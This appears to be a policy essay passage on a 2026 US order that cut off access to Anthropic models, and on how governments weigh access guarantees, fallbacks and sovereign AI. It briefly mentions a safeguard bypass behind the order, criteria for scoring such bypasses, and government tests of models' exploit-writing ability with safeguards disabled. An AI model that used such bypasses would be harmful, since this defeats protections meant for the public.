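Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026), around the time of the June G7 summit, that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Christakis disagrees that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He thinks it may have reflected a legitimate security concern or simply been a disproportionate response. He is probably right about the motive,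 since the order did not single out Europe and Americans lost the models too. A French hospital planning to use an American model would still have to prepare for the next outage, whatever its cause.

The direct harm was small. The public had used Fable for three days when it went offline, it was gone for less than three weeks, and customers could fall back on the previous generation. Some businesses had already built the models into their work and had to stop mid-task. The way access returned may matter more to foreign governments than the interruption. American organisations got Mythos back first, while Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign partners. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models. In two weeks, Washington had in effect created tiers for model access without publishing a rule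 for how a country could move up.

### Guarantees and fallbacks

*Sovereign by necessity?*, published in August 2026 by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, proposes that governments negotiate for continued access as they do for energy and weapons. A guarantee would include published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies and some remedy if the supplier broke the agreement. Countries could ask for these terms when they buy the packages of chips, cloud services and models that Washington is promoting. Some have leverage, such as the Netherlands through ASML, and American AI companies increasingly need foreign revenue.

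Published criteria would have helped in June, because the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since started drafting such criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it and how easy it is to find. A government could tie its response to the score, with a warning or a new filter for a minor problem and a full shutdown only for the most serious. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) also calls for proportionate remedies.

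Suppliers are unlikely to give up the emergency shutdown altogether. A month's notice would reassure a customer, but it would leave a dangerous model running for a month. A guarantee can realistically rule out withdrawal for reasons such as a trade dispute, and require the supplier to restore access once the danger has passed. The customer then has to trust the supplier's account of the danger, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

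Woodward and Rogoyski do not expect promises to be enough, and point to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and then kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

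One proposal is for governments to seek only partial self-reliance in AI, because the estimated cost is tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for trying to keep up with the leading developers. A government would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep the weights of an open model on its own machines. It would have enough chips to run that model for essential services and would regularly practise switching to it. Running the model is harder than storing its weights, since Kimi K3, for example, needs at least 64 chips to serve under its developer's recommendations.

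Such a fallback would be weakest in cybersecurity, the field that prompted the June order. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller difference.

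A country with a working fallback can accept American models more readily, because losing them would be only a setback. But the threat of withdrawing them would then give the United States less leverage. A supplier that wants other countries to depend on its models has to accept some loss of leverage, or cautious customers will avoid those models.

### Whether governments changed their plans

India offers the most direct evidence. Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, reports that after the order the Indian government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, to limit the damage from future restrictions. Within two days of the shutdown, Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument yet*, reported that others in India had proposed a $5 billion annual fund or wider use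 of open models.

India, however, was already building its own AI projects, and by mid-2026 it had more national ones than any other country, so the order may have strengthened an existing policy more than it changed one. Britain's main programmes also predate the order. The government launched the £500 million investment phase of its Sovereign AI Unit in April, two months before Anthropic's models went offline. Even in America, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, a week before the order, told national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

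The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries may turn to Chinese AI instead. Some had adopted Chinese models before June, and none is known to have switched because of the order. The governments that reacted mostly talked about having a domestic fallback. An Indian data centre running an open-weight model would have kept working through those 18 days in June, though it would probably have used Nvidia chips.
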